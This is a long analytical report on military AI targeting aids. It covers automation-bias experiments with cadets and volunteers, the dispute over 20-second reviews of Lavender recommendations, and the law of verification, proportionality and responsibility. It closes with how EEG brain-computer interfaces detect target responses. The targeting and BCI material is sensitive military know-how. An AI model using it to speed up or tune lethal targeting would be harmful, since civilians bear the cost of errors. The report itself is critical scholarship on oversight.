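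Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The survey described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

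The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | All such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong |
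| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) | All such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong |
| Model estimate of following wrong advice | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | Only rounds with wrong advice; 870 across both groups |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. The model estimates cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high, which is expected if the AI was wrong in roughly half of the rounds. The 8.3% estimate, or about one in twelve, is more useful for judging how often a cadet accepts a bad recommendation.

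The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine-tenths of it. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but this comparison seems weak to us given how they counted. We also can't infer much from the similar rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, about whether the two groups reject good advice equally often.

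The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that West Point's training in technology and high-stakes decisions may help, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing between two answers. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained when the model adjusted for practice scores, but AI knowledge had no significant effect, so the results do not show which part of a cadet's background matters.

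Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while it made no significant difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence, but it could also be read as a weakness. They randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the "well tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other and the cadets were responding to a label. That is sensible where labels are accurate, but a supplier or a headquarters could also attach a reassuring label to a poor tool.

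The study has other limits. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Every participant who could revise an answer had first received advice, so the experiment could not test for errors of omission. It also took a median of 12 minutes and put nobody's life at risk, so its conditions were unlike those of a night shift in a targeting cell.

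### Why earlier volunteers followed bad advice more often

In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on AI advice most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after the advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so they measure the advice's influence, not the rate of error.

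Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which disagreed with them at random in half of the trials. Participants could then revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

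When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates, 61.9% and 66.7%. Accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% when the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A human-like appearance mattered little, since participants still reversed 65.1% of the answers disputed by a machine that gave its advice only in a text box.

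Part of the gap between these results and the cadets' comes from the denominators. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, whereas the cadets' figures include rounds in which they and the AI agreed. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the cadets' first answers had been right in only half of the rounds with wrong advice, their 20 errors would be about 16% of the cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted them.

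We think the ability to check the advice explains more of the difference. In the easier aircraft rounds, the image and a guide gave participants enough information to check an answer. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished, and those who changed their answer to match the robot's had been less confident at first than those who kept theirs (49% against 66% in the first experiment). The researchers also gave no feedback on accuracy, so participants could not learn that the robot's advice was useless. The studies also used different kinds of participants, and Holbrook and colleagues' were university volunteers and people recruited online.

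Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military target identification. Their study may still be a fair warning about targeting software that shows an analyst only a score or a summary, without access to the image or the original report. An analyst using such software is in a situation more like that of their participants than that of the cadets who compared a wing with a diagram.

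### Experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found the opposite of deference in a larger and more realistic experiment that used a replica of a real decision-support system's interface. Across two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

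This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the computer proposes. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. Its main comparison is between a machine and a human source, which would not show whether people approve too many strikes from both. The word "aversion" also implies that participants rejected good advice, but lower approval of a strike that would kill many civilians might be either an error or desirable caution. As one reader of Schneier on Security pointed out, people may also behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them.

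In a survey of officers at two American war colleges, Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) tested what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all mattered. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and an officer who sincerely reports conditional trust can still accept a bad recommendation when tired.

Most experiments concern identification, but commanders also have to weigh lives against military aims. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Robots in the moral loop* with 62 American military cadets. For three months, 41 of the cadets had worked with a talking robot as their adviser and 21 with a human. They then chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After they recorded a choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which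 in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians.

Thirty of the 62 cadets moved towards the adviser's first recommendation, and the proportions were almost the same for the robot adviser (20 of 41) and the human one (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 moved again, and 16 ended up back at their original choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of these changes counts as automation bias. The result still matters for proportionality because it suggests that a short recommendation can alter how an officer weighs civilian lives, even when it contains no new facts.

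### How many minutes a reviewer has

All these participants could give each case their attention. In an operation, the time available depends on staffing and volume:

minutes per recommendation = reviewers × minutes in a shift ÷ recommendations.

Twenty reviewers on 8-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes between them, which gives them 9.6 minutes per recommendation if they receive 1,000 and 1.9 minutes if they receive 5,000. These are upper limits, because they assume no breaks, meetings or computer problems, and only one reviewer per case. If two people must check every recommendation, the times fall to 4.8 minutes and just under one minute.

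A reviewer with 9.6 minutes might open the latest image of the warehouse, check its date and read one of the reports behind the recommendation, but a reviewer with 1.9 minutes may have time to read only the summary and the score, the parts the software produced.

Kurilla's figure of a thousand targets a day is less extreme than it sounds if the staff work around the clock. Three shifts of 20 reviewers would have 28.8 minutes per target, minus the time they spend on recommendations they reject. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Twenty reviewers working one eight-hour shift could spend more than three hours on each of those 50. Reviewers have less time for each target when the number of recommendations grows faster than the number of reviewers, or when a headquarters uses the software as a reason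 to cut the staff who would check its output.

Reviewers could divide their time unequally, spending one minute on each of 800 routine cases and 44 minutes on each of the other 200. This works only if they can tell which 200 need more attention. If they sort cases by the tool's confidence score, the mistakes with the highest scores will get the least scrutiny.

### The dispute over 20 seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that people reviewing the output of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected fighters, spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His report, based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, is the source of the most quoted claim about review time. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader at Schneier on Security, repeats the claim that many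 operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. It also says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 9.6 minutes each, they would take 740 shifts. Reviewing names quickly would therefore save an army a great deal of labour, but this does not establish that reviewers did so.

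Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They rely on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They read the use of Lavender as reflecting the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a short footnote and treat the wider controversy as outside the scope of their paper, so it casts doubt on the 20-second figure but does not fully rebut it.

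Mimran, an Israeli expert on military technology and law, also describes a slower process. He told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations in which a team weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of attacking a target that a system had located. He stressed that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. His account is first-hand, but it covers the review of buildings Gospel proposes, not how long reviewers spent on the people Lavender flagged.

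These accounts could all be partly right, since practice may have differed between units, ranks of target or months of the war. The twenty seconds may have been a final approval after hours of work by others, or the only human check. Settling the matter would require logs of review times, which none of the accounts includes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human judgement came earlier, when a commander chose how much confidence to require, and that choice affected thousands of people at once.

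### What might improve the checking

Training is the most popular remedy. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI, which asks them to train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce automation bias. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2025) also recommends practical guidance and training in the critical assessment of outputs. The West Point results are encouraging, but they reflect four years at a military academy, and a short course may not have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn's curve gives some reason to worry that a brief introduction, such as the eight-hour Maven course the US Army has been preparing, could make users more confident before it makes them more careful. This is speculation, because the curve is based on comparing different people, not on following the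 same people through a course. An army could test it by giving trainees some recommendations it knows to be wrong, both before and after the course.

The case for independent verification is stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and check it for themselves. But independence is hard to achieve. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors for unrelated reasons, only 9% get past both. If both read the same faulty summary, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

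Long experience with a tool may also weaken a reviewer's independence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after the researchers removed it. A better second reviewer would be someone who had not seen the recommendation and had access to a source the software did not use.

Designers can also show uncertainty or the reasons behind a recommendation. In *Black Box Warfare*, giving people more information removed the difference between machine and human sources, and the abstract says they evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. Showing that this protects civilians would require evidence that approvals fall for bad recommendations as well as rise for good ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people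 who know little about AI. A displayed probability can also be precise but badly wrong, as it was in the Air Force's experimental program.

The last remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation, or giving the recommendation only on request, because such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already chosen an answer, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. About half of the cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study also changed a choice they had recorded. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so recording a judgement may have reduced the advice's influence without eliminating it.

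A recorded judgement is useful even if it does not change the reviewer's mind, because it lets supervisors see how often the software changed a decision and whether the change was an improvement. However, reviewers are often looking at the warehouse because the software recommended it. They could still study the images and reports first, with the label and score hidden, and write down what they appear to show. That takes several minutes per case, and a cell with 20 reviewers and 5,000 recommendations per shift does not have enough time.

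## How machine estimates enter legal judgements

AI tools produce numbers for two of the judgements an attacker must make: whether a target is military, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. For example, a tool might label a warehouse a rocket store with 80% confidence and forecast that bombing it will kill four civilians. Whether the warehouse holds rockets is a question of fact, so better evidence can correct the 80% figure. Better evidence can also improve the casualty forecast, but the attacker must still judge whether four deaths would be excessive.

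### What verification requires

Most legal writing on verification with AI concerns the person who approves the recommendation. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty begins much earlier and that the force must take every feasible precaution at each stage, because a mistake at any stage can put a civilian on the target list. Lawyers decide what kinds of people or objects the force may attack. Staff choose a method for finding them and the features that will count as signs of them. The software and a reviewer then sort individual cases, and someone has to locate the person or building.

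Locating the target matters as much as classifying it. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. Even a careful legal review of the intended target could not have protected the people in the embassy. AI tools create a similar risk when one program classifies a person from records and another later locates them, for instance by their phone. If each program is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right only 81% of the time.

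Wolf's first precaution specific to AI is to establish the tool's rate of false positives. His examples use that phrase for both the share of civilians wrongly flagged and the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the illustrative city of a million adults described earlier, the program wrongly flagged 1% of civilians, but civilians made up about 26% of its list. A commander deciding whether to trust a name on the list needs the 26% figure, and it must come from conditions like those of the planned attack, with similar sensors, weather, enemy tactics and proportion of fighters. A tool without such test results can still give analysts a lead to investigate, but its confidence score is poor evidence that a target is lawful.

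The reviewer also needs to know what the score measures. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can itself make a person a lawful target, whereas frequently changing phones at most hints that the person belongs to such a group. Wolf calls signs like phone-changing proxy features, and points out that even a uniform is one, though usually a reliable one in a conventional war. Weak proxies can be informative together. In his invented example, a person who shows all ten weak signs has a 90% probability of being a lawful target, and a person who shows nine has an 80% or 75% probability. Those probabilities hold only while the link between the signs and being a lawful target stays the same.

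### Independent evidence and remaining doubt

A reviewer can judge from the software's evidence whether the result seems right, or can apply a test the software has not used. Wolf doubts that reviewers can retrace a complex classification in the time they usually have. A new test is more promising, but only if it separates civilians from fighters. According to the disputed +972 Magazine report on Lavender, operators checked that the proposed target was a man. Suppose half of the 9,700 civilians wrongly flagged in the illustrative city were women and all the fighters were men. The check would remove 4,850 civilians, but about 15% of the people left on the list would be civilians.

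A reviewer can calculate how much a second source should change an estimate. In another invented example, the software puts the probability that a warehouse holds rockets at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A new image then shows food deliveries. Analysts have found such deliveries at 10% of rocket stores and 60% of ordinary warehouses, so the image is six times as likely if the warehouse is ordinary. Dividing the odds by six gives 4 to 6, which is a probability of 40%. If the software had already taken the image into account, however, the reviewer should leave the odds at 4 to 1.

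The commander has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to attack. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects armed forces to express doubt as a probability and program a cut-off. He offers 80% certainty as an example and 50% as the lowest defensible value, since below that the target is more likely to be civilian than military. The 50% floor rules out the worst settings but protects civilians only weakly. A force that attacked people who each had a 51% probability of being fighters would, on average, attack 49 civilians for every 51 fighters, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that people are presumed civilian in case of doubt.

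A commander who is still in doubt can look for more evidence, wait or abandon the attack. How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible, and Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. If checking halves a tool's errors, it prevents 100 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations when the tool is wrong in 200 of them, but only five when it is wrong in 10. The law may therefore require a delay to check the less accurate tool even when the same delay would be unreasonable for the more accurate one. Delay is also a greater military disadvantage when the target is a launcher about to fire than when it is a warehouse that analysts have watched for weeks.

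A headquarters could abuse this standard by cutting its reviewers, giving the remaining staff too many recommendations to check and then claiming that longer checks were not feasible. But Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so investigators should ask whether the headquarters could have assigned more reviewers or accepted fewer recommendations.

### What goes into a casualty forecast

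Armed forces estimated civilian harm with software long before the current AI tools. Vestner describes the American collateral damage methodology as a procedure with five levels that draws on test data, past observations and models of weapons' effects. In simplified form,

expected deaths = the sum, over all civilians who might be nearby, of (probability of being there × probability of dying if there).

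Engineers can test the blast part of this calculation on weapons ranges. The number of people present is usually harder to establish, because it changes with the hour, the season and the fighting. Planners may use tables of typical population density for a type of district, but these do not count the people actually there on a given night. One American program that Vestner mentions estimates the number of non-combatants and can infer an area's demographics from the types of vehicles parked there. AI could improve such estimates by analysing recent video or phone activity, though it may still miss people who are indoors or have no phone.

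Some estimation models also leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as disease after a strike cuts off a water supply. When the target is a warehouse full of rockets, the secondary explosion may be the main danger to people nearby.

### One strike and four predicted deaths

Suppose new evidence has confirmed the rockets, and the software now forecasts 4 civilian deaths with a range of 0 to 12. The commander should first find out what the range means. If it covers 90% of outcomes, one strike in ten will kill more than 12 civilians, since no strike can kill fewer than zero.

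A forecast of four deaths on average, with a range of 0 to 12, can describe different situations. In one, people pass the warehouse at all hours and a strike would most likely kill about four of them. In the other, a family of 12 sleeps next door one night in three, and a strike on one of those nights would kill them all. A strike could never kill exactly four people in this second case, and the commander can avoid the deaths by watching the house and waiting until it is empty. Someone who sees only the forecast would not know that waiting could make such a difference.

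The forecast is most useful for comparing ways of carrying out the strike. If a smaller bomb at another hour would destroy the rockets just as reliably and the software predicts one death instead of four, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the smaller bomb. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether four deaths would have been excessive. It may be sound even when both forecasts are too low, if the same error affects them equally.

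The forecast lacks information needed for other parts of the legal judgement. It covers only deaths, but the proportionality rule also includes injuries and damage to civilian objects. It also assumes that the people in the warehouse are fighters. If the commander had relied on the software's original 80% figure, there would have been a 20% chance that the people inside were ten civilian workers. Expected civilian deaths would have been 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14, or 6. A low casualty forecast cannot make up for poor verification, because the forecast depends on who the planners think is a civilian.

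The commander must also assess the military advantage. Analysts can estimate how many rockets the strike would destroy, how soon the enemy could replace them, and perhaps how many attacks this would prevent. Someone still has to decide how much that gain counts against the lives of people next door, and whether the harm is excessive. Some commentators take "excessive" to mean a significant imbalance rather than a slight excess.

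Vestner describes a computational model, by Tomasz Zurek and others, that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and to forms of military advantage such as captured ground or lower enemy morale. In a simplified version, destroying a warehouse of rockets might have an advantage score of 10 and kill four civilians. If each death counts for 2, the harm scores 8 and the strike passes, but if each counts for 3, the harm scores 12 and the strike fails. More surveillance of the warehouse would not help anyone choose between 2 and 3.

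### The argument that counting displaces judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may turn proportionality into a calculation and push aside legal and ethical reasoning. She accepts that the tools can improve awareness of the battlefield and sometimes help prevent violations. But she worries that commanders will come to treat an output as a justification, with little time to question it.

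She presents AI as the next step in a longer trend towards quantifying war. In Vietnam, American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far the government controlled each village. The scores rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, and failed to capture what was happening in the villages. The episode became an example of treating whatever one cannot measure as unimportant, known as the McNamara fallacy after the defence secretary Robert McNamara. Planners later went from estimating infrastructure damage to estimating civilian deaths. After 2001 the United States carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour matched a pattern, without necessarily knowing their names.

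The village scores failed partly because the inputs were bad, and a more honest count would have been useful, so this history doesn't show that counting itself is harmful. But the scores also encouraged officials to manage the score instead of the problem. Something similar could happen with the warehouse if staff work to bring the forecast below an approval limit and stop looking for ways to spare the family next door. A commander can also anchor on the forecast. After seeing "4", they may raise their estimate to only 5 or 6 when new evidence should move it to 15.

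Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, argues that software influences the legal reasoning itself. She considers tools unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. A machine-learning system compares a case with patterns in its training data, whereas the commander has to judge the particular attack in its own circumstances. The system also cannot value human life, which she regards as part of the judgement. She also worries about tools that only supply information, because somebody has already selected and labelled what appears on the screen. If the software marks every armed man near the warehouse as a fighter, men guarding their own homes are left out of the civilian count, and the lawyer may never learn that the label was open to dispute.

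Woodcock also rejects the question of whether AI could comply with the law better than people do, because she thinks the proportionality rule requires a certain quality of reasoning as well as good results. A critic could reply that the rule exists to limit civilian suffering, so a procedure that reliably prevented excessive attacks would serve it even if it looked little like legal reasoning. This objection is reasonable in principle, but testing it would require an agreed measure of which attacks were excessive, and people disagree about that.

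The experiments described earlier give these arguments mixed support. An adviser swayed cadets on how many civilians to sacrifice, which fits Woodcock's concern, but the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of the machine than of human sources. The risk that a tool will displace human judgement therefore depends on the tool and the working conditions, and Dorsey's warning does not establish how often this happens.

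### The case for putting numbers on vague terms

Vestner expects AI to make the law more determinate. Software needs exact settings, so a state that programs it must define "doubt", "military advantage" and "excessive" precisely. He thinks commanders will then apply the same definitions even without AI, since one set is simpler for an organisation than two. Allies that operate together may share their definitions, which could lead to common standards.

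The strongest part of this case concerns consistency. Two commanders who both claim to act "in good faith" may require very different levels of certainty, and neither may be able to state the level. If the threshold is written down, a lawyer can challenge it before anyone uses it, and an investigator can check whether staff followed it. An armed force can also compare a numerical forecast with the result, which it cannot do with an officer's intuition that casualties will be "low". If it predicts four civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes and later finds that 900 civilians died, it knows that its method is wrong.

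Unaided human judgement is also a poor standard. People chose the wrong building in Belgrade, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data. Experts have not agreed on what "excessive" means, and Vestner notes that an international meeting convened by the ICRC in 2016 brought little clarity on how to assess it. Critics of AI estimates should compare them with the estimates tired people make under pressure, rather than with those of a wise commander who has plenty of time.

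But consistent answers can still be wrong, and turning a legal term into a setting can change its meaning. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on whether the person's act is meant to support one side against another. Vestner predicts that software will infer this from observable behaviour. A man forced at gunpoint to carry crates to a rocket crew would look the same as a volunteer. The software would be assessing his movements, which are easier to measure, instead of his purpose.

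Fixed cut-offs can also ignore how many people a precaution might save. Vestner suggests that an army might treat a precaution as infeasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and also conflicts sharply with military needs. A measure with a 15% chance of saving 12 people would fall below the 20% cut-off, while one with a 60% chance of saving one person would pass, even though the first would save 1.8 lives on average and the second only 0.6.

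Vestner forecasts how the law will develop but does not test whether quantified judgements are better. He concedes that states may refuse to agree on numbers because vague rules leave them more freedom. A state that chose its own numbers could keep them classified, so its officers would have a clearer standard but civilians and foreign courts would not. His case for using numbers is most convincing for factual estimates, such as how many people are in a building, and for exposing choices that commanders already make without stating them. Dorsey's and Woodcock's objections are most convincing when commanders weigh lives against military gain, where a number reflects somebody's choice and cannot prove it right.

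### A casualty limit applied to thousands of strikes

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, turned such a choice into policy by setting the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. American forces used different values for different operations and kinds of target, including zero in some cases and a reported 30 in the Iraq war. The Pentagon had dropped NCVs from its doctrine by 2018. They were meant to send difficult cases up the chain of command, and falling below the limit did not make a strike lawful. For example, killing four civilians to destroy one empty lorry could well be excessive even under a limit of 30.

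Software can turn a limit on expected deaths, meant to trigger further review, into something like a permission. If the screen shows a green mark beside every strike below the limit, busy staff may stop weighing those strikes. The person who set the limit has then decided on thousands of attacks without knowing the target, the neighbours or the military gain in any of them. If the limit is five deaths per strike and the forecast for each is four, 1,000 strikes could be expected to kill 4,000 people without a senior officer reviewing any of the strikes. The software would have applied the policy correctly, so blaming the software would let the policy's author escape scrutiny.

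Whether a strike passes a limit on civilian deaths depends on which figure staff compare with the limit. The warehouse strike passes a limit of five if they use the average of 4, and fails if they use the upper end of the range, 12. Strikes are also more likely to pass when the software underestimates deaths. Suppose 100 planned strikes would each kill six civilians on average, but the software forecasts four deaths for half of them and eight for the rest. A limit of five clears the 50 strikes with the low forecast. Staff expect 200 deaths from those strikes but should expect 300. An army could detect this bias by comparing forecasts with later investigations, but only if it investigates strikes with low forecasts as thoroughly as those with high forecasts.

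### Who answers when the advice is wrong

Suppose the force bombs the warehouse on the software's recommendation, then finds that it held only food. Whether relying on the software was reasonable depends on what people knew, and could have found out, before the strike. The commander has a good defence if testers had measured the tool's errors in similar conditions, staff used it for its tested purpose, someone made the independent checks that time allowed, and nothing in the available information contradicted the result. A supplier's claim that the tool is "highly accurate" would not be enough. The defence also weakens with each known error, so it would be weaker for a commander who knew the software had already mistaken two food stores for rocket stores and approved a third strike without extra checks.

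A commander needs to know what kind of evidence the program uses, why it produced a particular result and how it tends to fail, but does not have to understand its mathematics. Investigators will need the same information later. If the system keeps no record of what the screen displayed, they may be unable to tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one.

An operator's responsibility depends on what checks the job allowed. An operator who could easily have opened an up-to-date image but didn't has failed to take a feasible precaution. If the operator had 90 seconds and no access to images, they could do little, and responsibility shifts towards the commander who organised the work that way. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent violations by those under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them, so a commander cannot meet this duty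 by having a junior person sign every approval.

Criminal liability is harder to establish than a breach of the rules on precautions. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a person who sincerely believed a false recommendation will often lack both. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, a standard that could cover someone who knew a tool was unreliable and used it anyway. Ordinary carelessness would usually lead to disciplinary action at most.

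Developers may cause the error, for example by mislabelling training images or concealing bad test results. But the precaution duties fall on those who plan or decide on attacks, which usually excludes software engineers. Prosecutors would normally have to show that a developer knowingly helped with a crime, and the International Criminal Court's rule on assistance requires that the helper acted in order to facilitate it. In the United States, the government contractor defence can also protect a company from civil claims if it met government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of.

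The state has the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. It cannot avoid this by blaming a supplier or a program. But it owes compensation only if there was a violation, and many lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not one. In that case the families of the dead may receive no more than a voluntary payment.

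AI makes this doctrine harder to apply because a force can know its error rate in advance. If 3% of recommendations remain wrong after every check, a force that acts on 1,000 of them can expect to hit about 30 wrong targets, though it does not know which. Each of those strikes may look like an honest mistake when investigators examine it alone, but whoever accepted the 3% could have foreseen the total. If that person could feasibly have lowered the rate, the case for holding them and their state responsible is stronger than the case against the last operator. The law sets no maximum error rate. Wolf suggests that attacks may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if the rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct the errors, but 3% is probably much too low for that.

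## How brain-computer interfaces read a response to a possible target

People who review AI recommendations answer with a mouse or keyboard, while a brain-computer interface (BCI) takes part of the answer from their brain activity. In the design that matters most for targeting, an analyst watches a fast stream of pictures while a computer monitors their brain activity for the electrical response that tends to follow when they see what they are searching for. The computer uses this weak and noisy signal to estimate whether a picture stood out to the analyst, but it does not read a thought such as "that is a rocket launcher".

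### From the electrodes to an output

In every BCI, sensors record a signal, software cleans it, a decoder turns it into a score or a category, and a screen or a machine responds to the result. Most experiments on target detection use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp through electrodes in a cap. The response used in *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* (Matran-Fernandez and Poli, 2017) reaches only two or three millionths of a volt. A blink or a clenched jaw can produce a much larger signal.

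Their experiment gives an idea of the processing involved. Each of 64 electrodes took 2,048 readings a second. Software removed frequencies outside the useful range, subtracted the estimated effect of eye movements, and cut out the part of the recording from 200 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appeared. It then reduced that part to 56 numbers, the voltage differences between four pairs of electrodes at 14 moments. A linear decoder multiplies each number x by a weight w and adds up the results:

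score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₆x₅₆ + b,

where b is a constant. A training program chooses the weights that best separate examples for which the researchers know the right answer. After that, the output depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

Brain signals differ so much between people that each user normally needs a separately trained decoder. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) describes a way to rank pictures of faces without labelled training examples. Its decoder ranks each picture using both 203 EEG measurements and a numerical description of the picture.

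An EEG cap is safe and easy to remove, but it records the blurred activity of many brain cells through the skull. Electrodes inside the brain record from much closer to the cells. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, note that implants can outperform EEG on some measures, but most require risky surgery. Other devices sit on the brain's surface or reach it through a blood vessel. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, an implant can also provoke an immune response that degrades the sensor over time. In 2024, Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* put the number of people who had received a BCI implant at about 50. Caps are more practical for a whole shift of analysts, since an army could hardly require them all to have brain surgery.

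### Commands that a person gives on purpose

An active BCI responds to a deliberate mental act, such as imagining a hand movement. This changes activity in brain areas that control movement, and a decoder can learn the pattern. White describes early results with implants in *Brave New World* (2008). By 2000 a monkey had guided a robotic arm 950 kilometres away over the internet, and in 2006 a person with paralysed limbs operated a simulated computer, a television and a robotic arm. In a later DARPA programme, patients controlled and felt a prosthetic arm and flew an aircraft in a simulator. Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues note in *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (2021) that these achievements required electrodes that penetrated the brain.

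In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a soldier who uses a BCI to fire a machine gun on an unmanned ground vehicle. The soldier searches through the vehicle's cameras, identifies a target, and fires by imagining that he is pressing a button. The BCI replaces only the physical button press. The soldier still has to recognise the target and decide to attack, so Koecke expects only a limited gain in speed. The decoder also adds a source of error, because it may detect a button press that the soldier did not intend.

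This vehicle is hypothetical. White mentions a 2007 patent, held jointly by Duke University and DARPA, that lists weapons among the possible uses of a device for recording neural signals, but the patent is not evidence of a working weapon.

### Pictures at five a second

A reactive BCI uses the brain's automatic response to something seen or heard. To search images this way, researchers use rapid serial visual presentation, in which pictures appear one after another in the same place on a screen. Koecke gives the usual interval as 200 to 500 milliseconds, or two to five pictures a second, though some experiments show up to ten. The viewer looks for one kind of object, such as aircraft on the ground, and does not have to press anything.

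The voltage at electrodes towards the back of the head rises roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, a response researchers call the P300. In the *EEGFaceSem* dataset (2026), participants watched streams of 70 faces at two a second and mentally noted those with a particular attribute. On average, their response to target faces was stronger than to the others from 250 to 600 milliseconds after the face appeared.

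Averaging over many showings cancels random noise, so the averaged response looks cleaner than the response to a single showing. A working system usually has to classify a picture after one showing. In the Chinese laboratory study *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017) say that detection performs worse with one showing than with several, so they displayed three pictures at once and made each target appear three times.

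Timing is another difficulty, because the response arrives after the picture has gone. If each picture lasts 200 milliseconds, the response to a target comes while the next two pictures are being shown in turn. The software has to record exactly when each picture appeared and match the response to the right one. Even at half a second per face, the recordings in *EEGFaceSem* can contain responses to neighbouring pictures.

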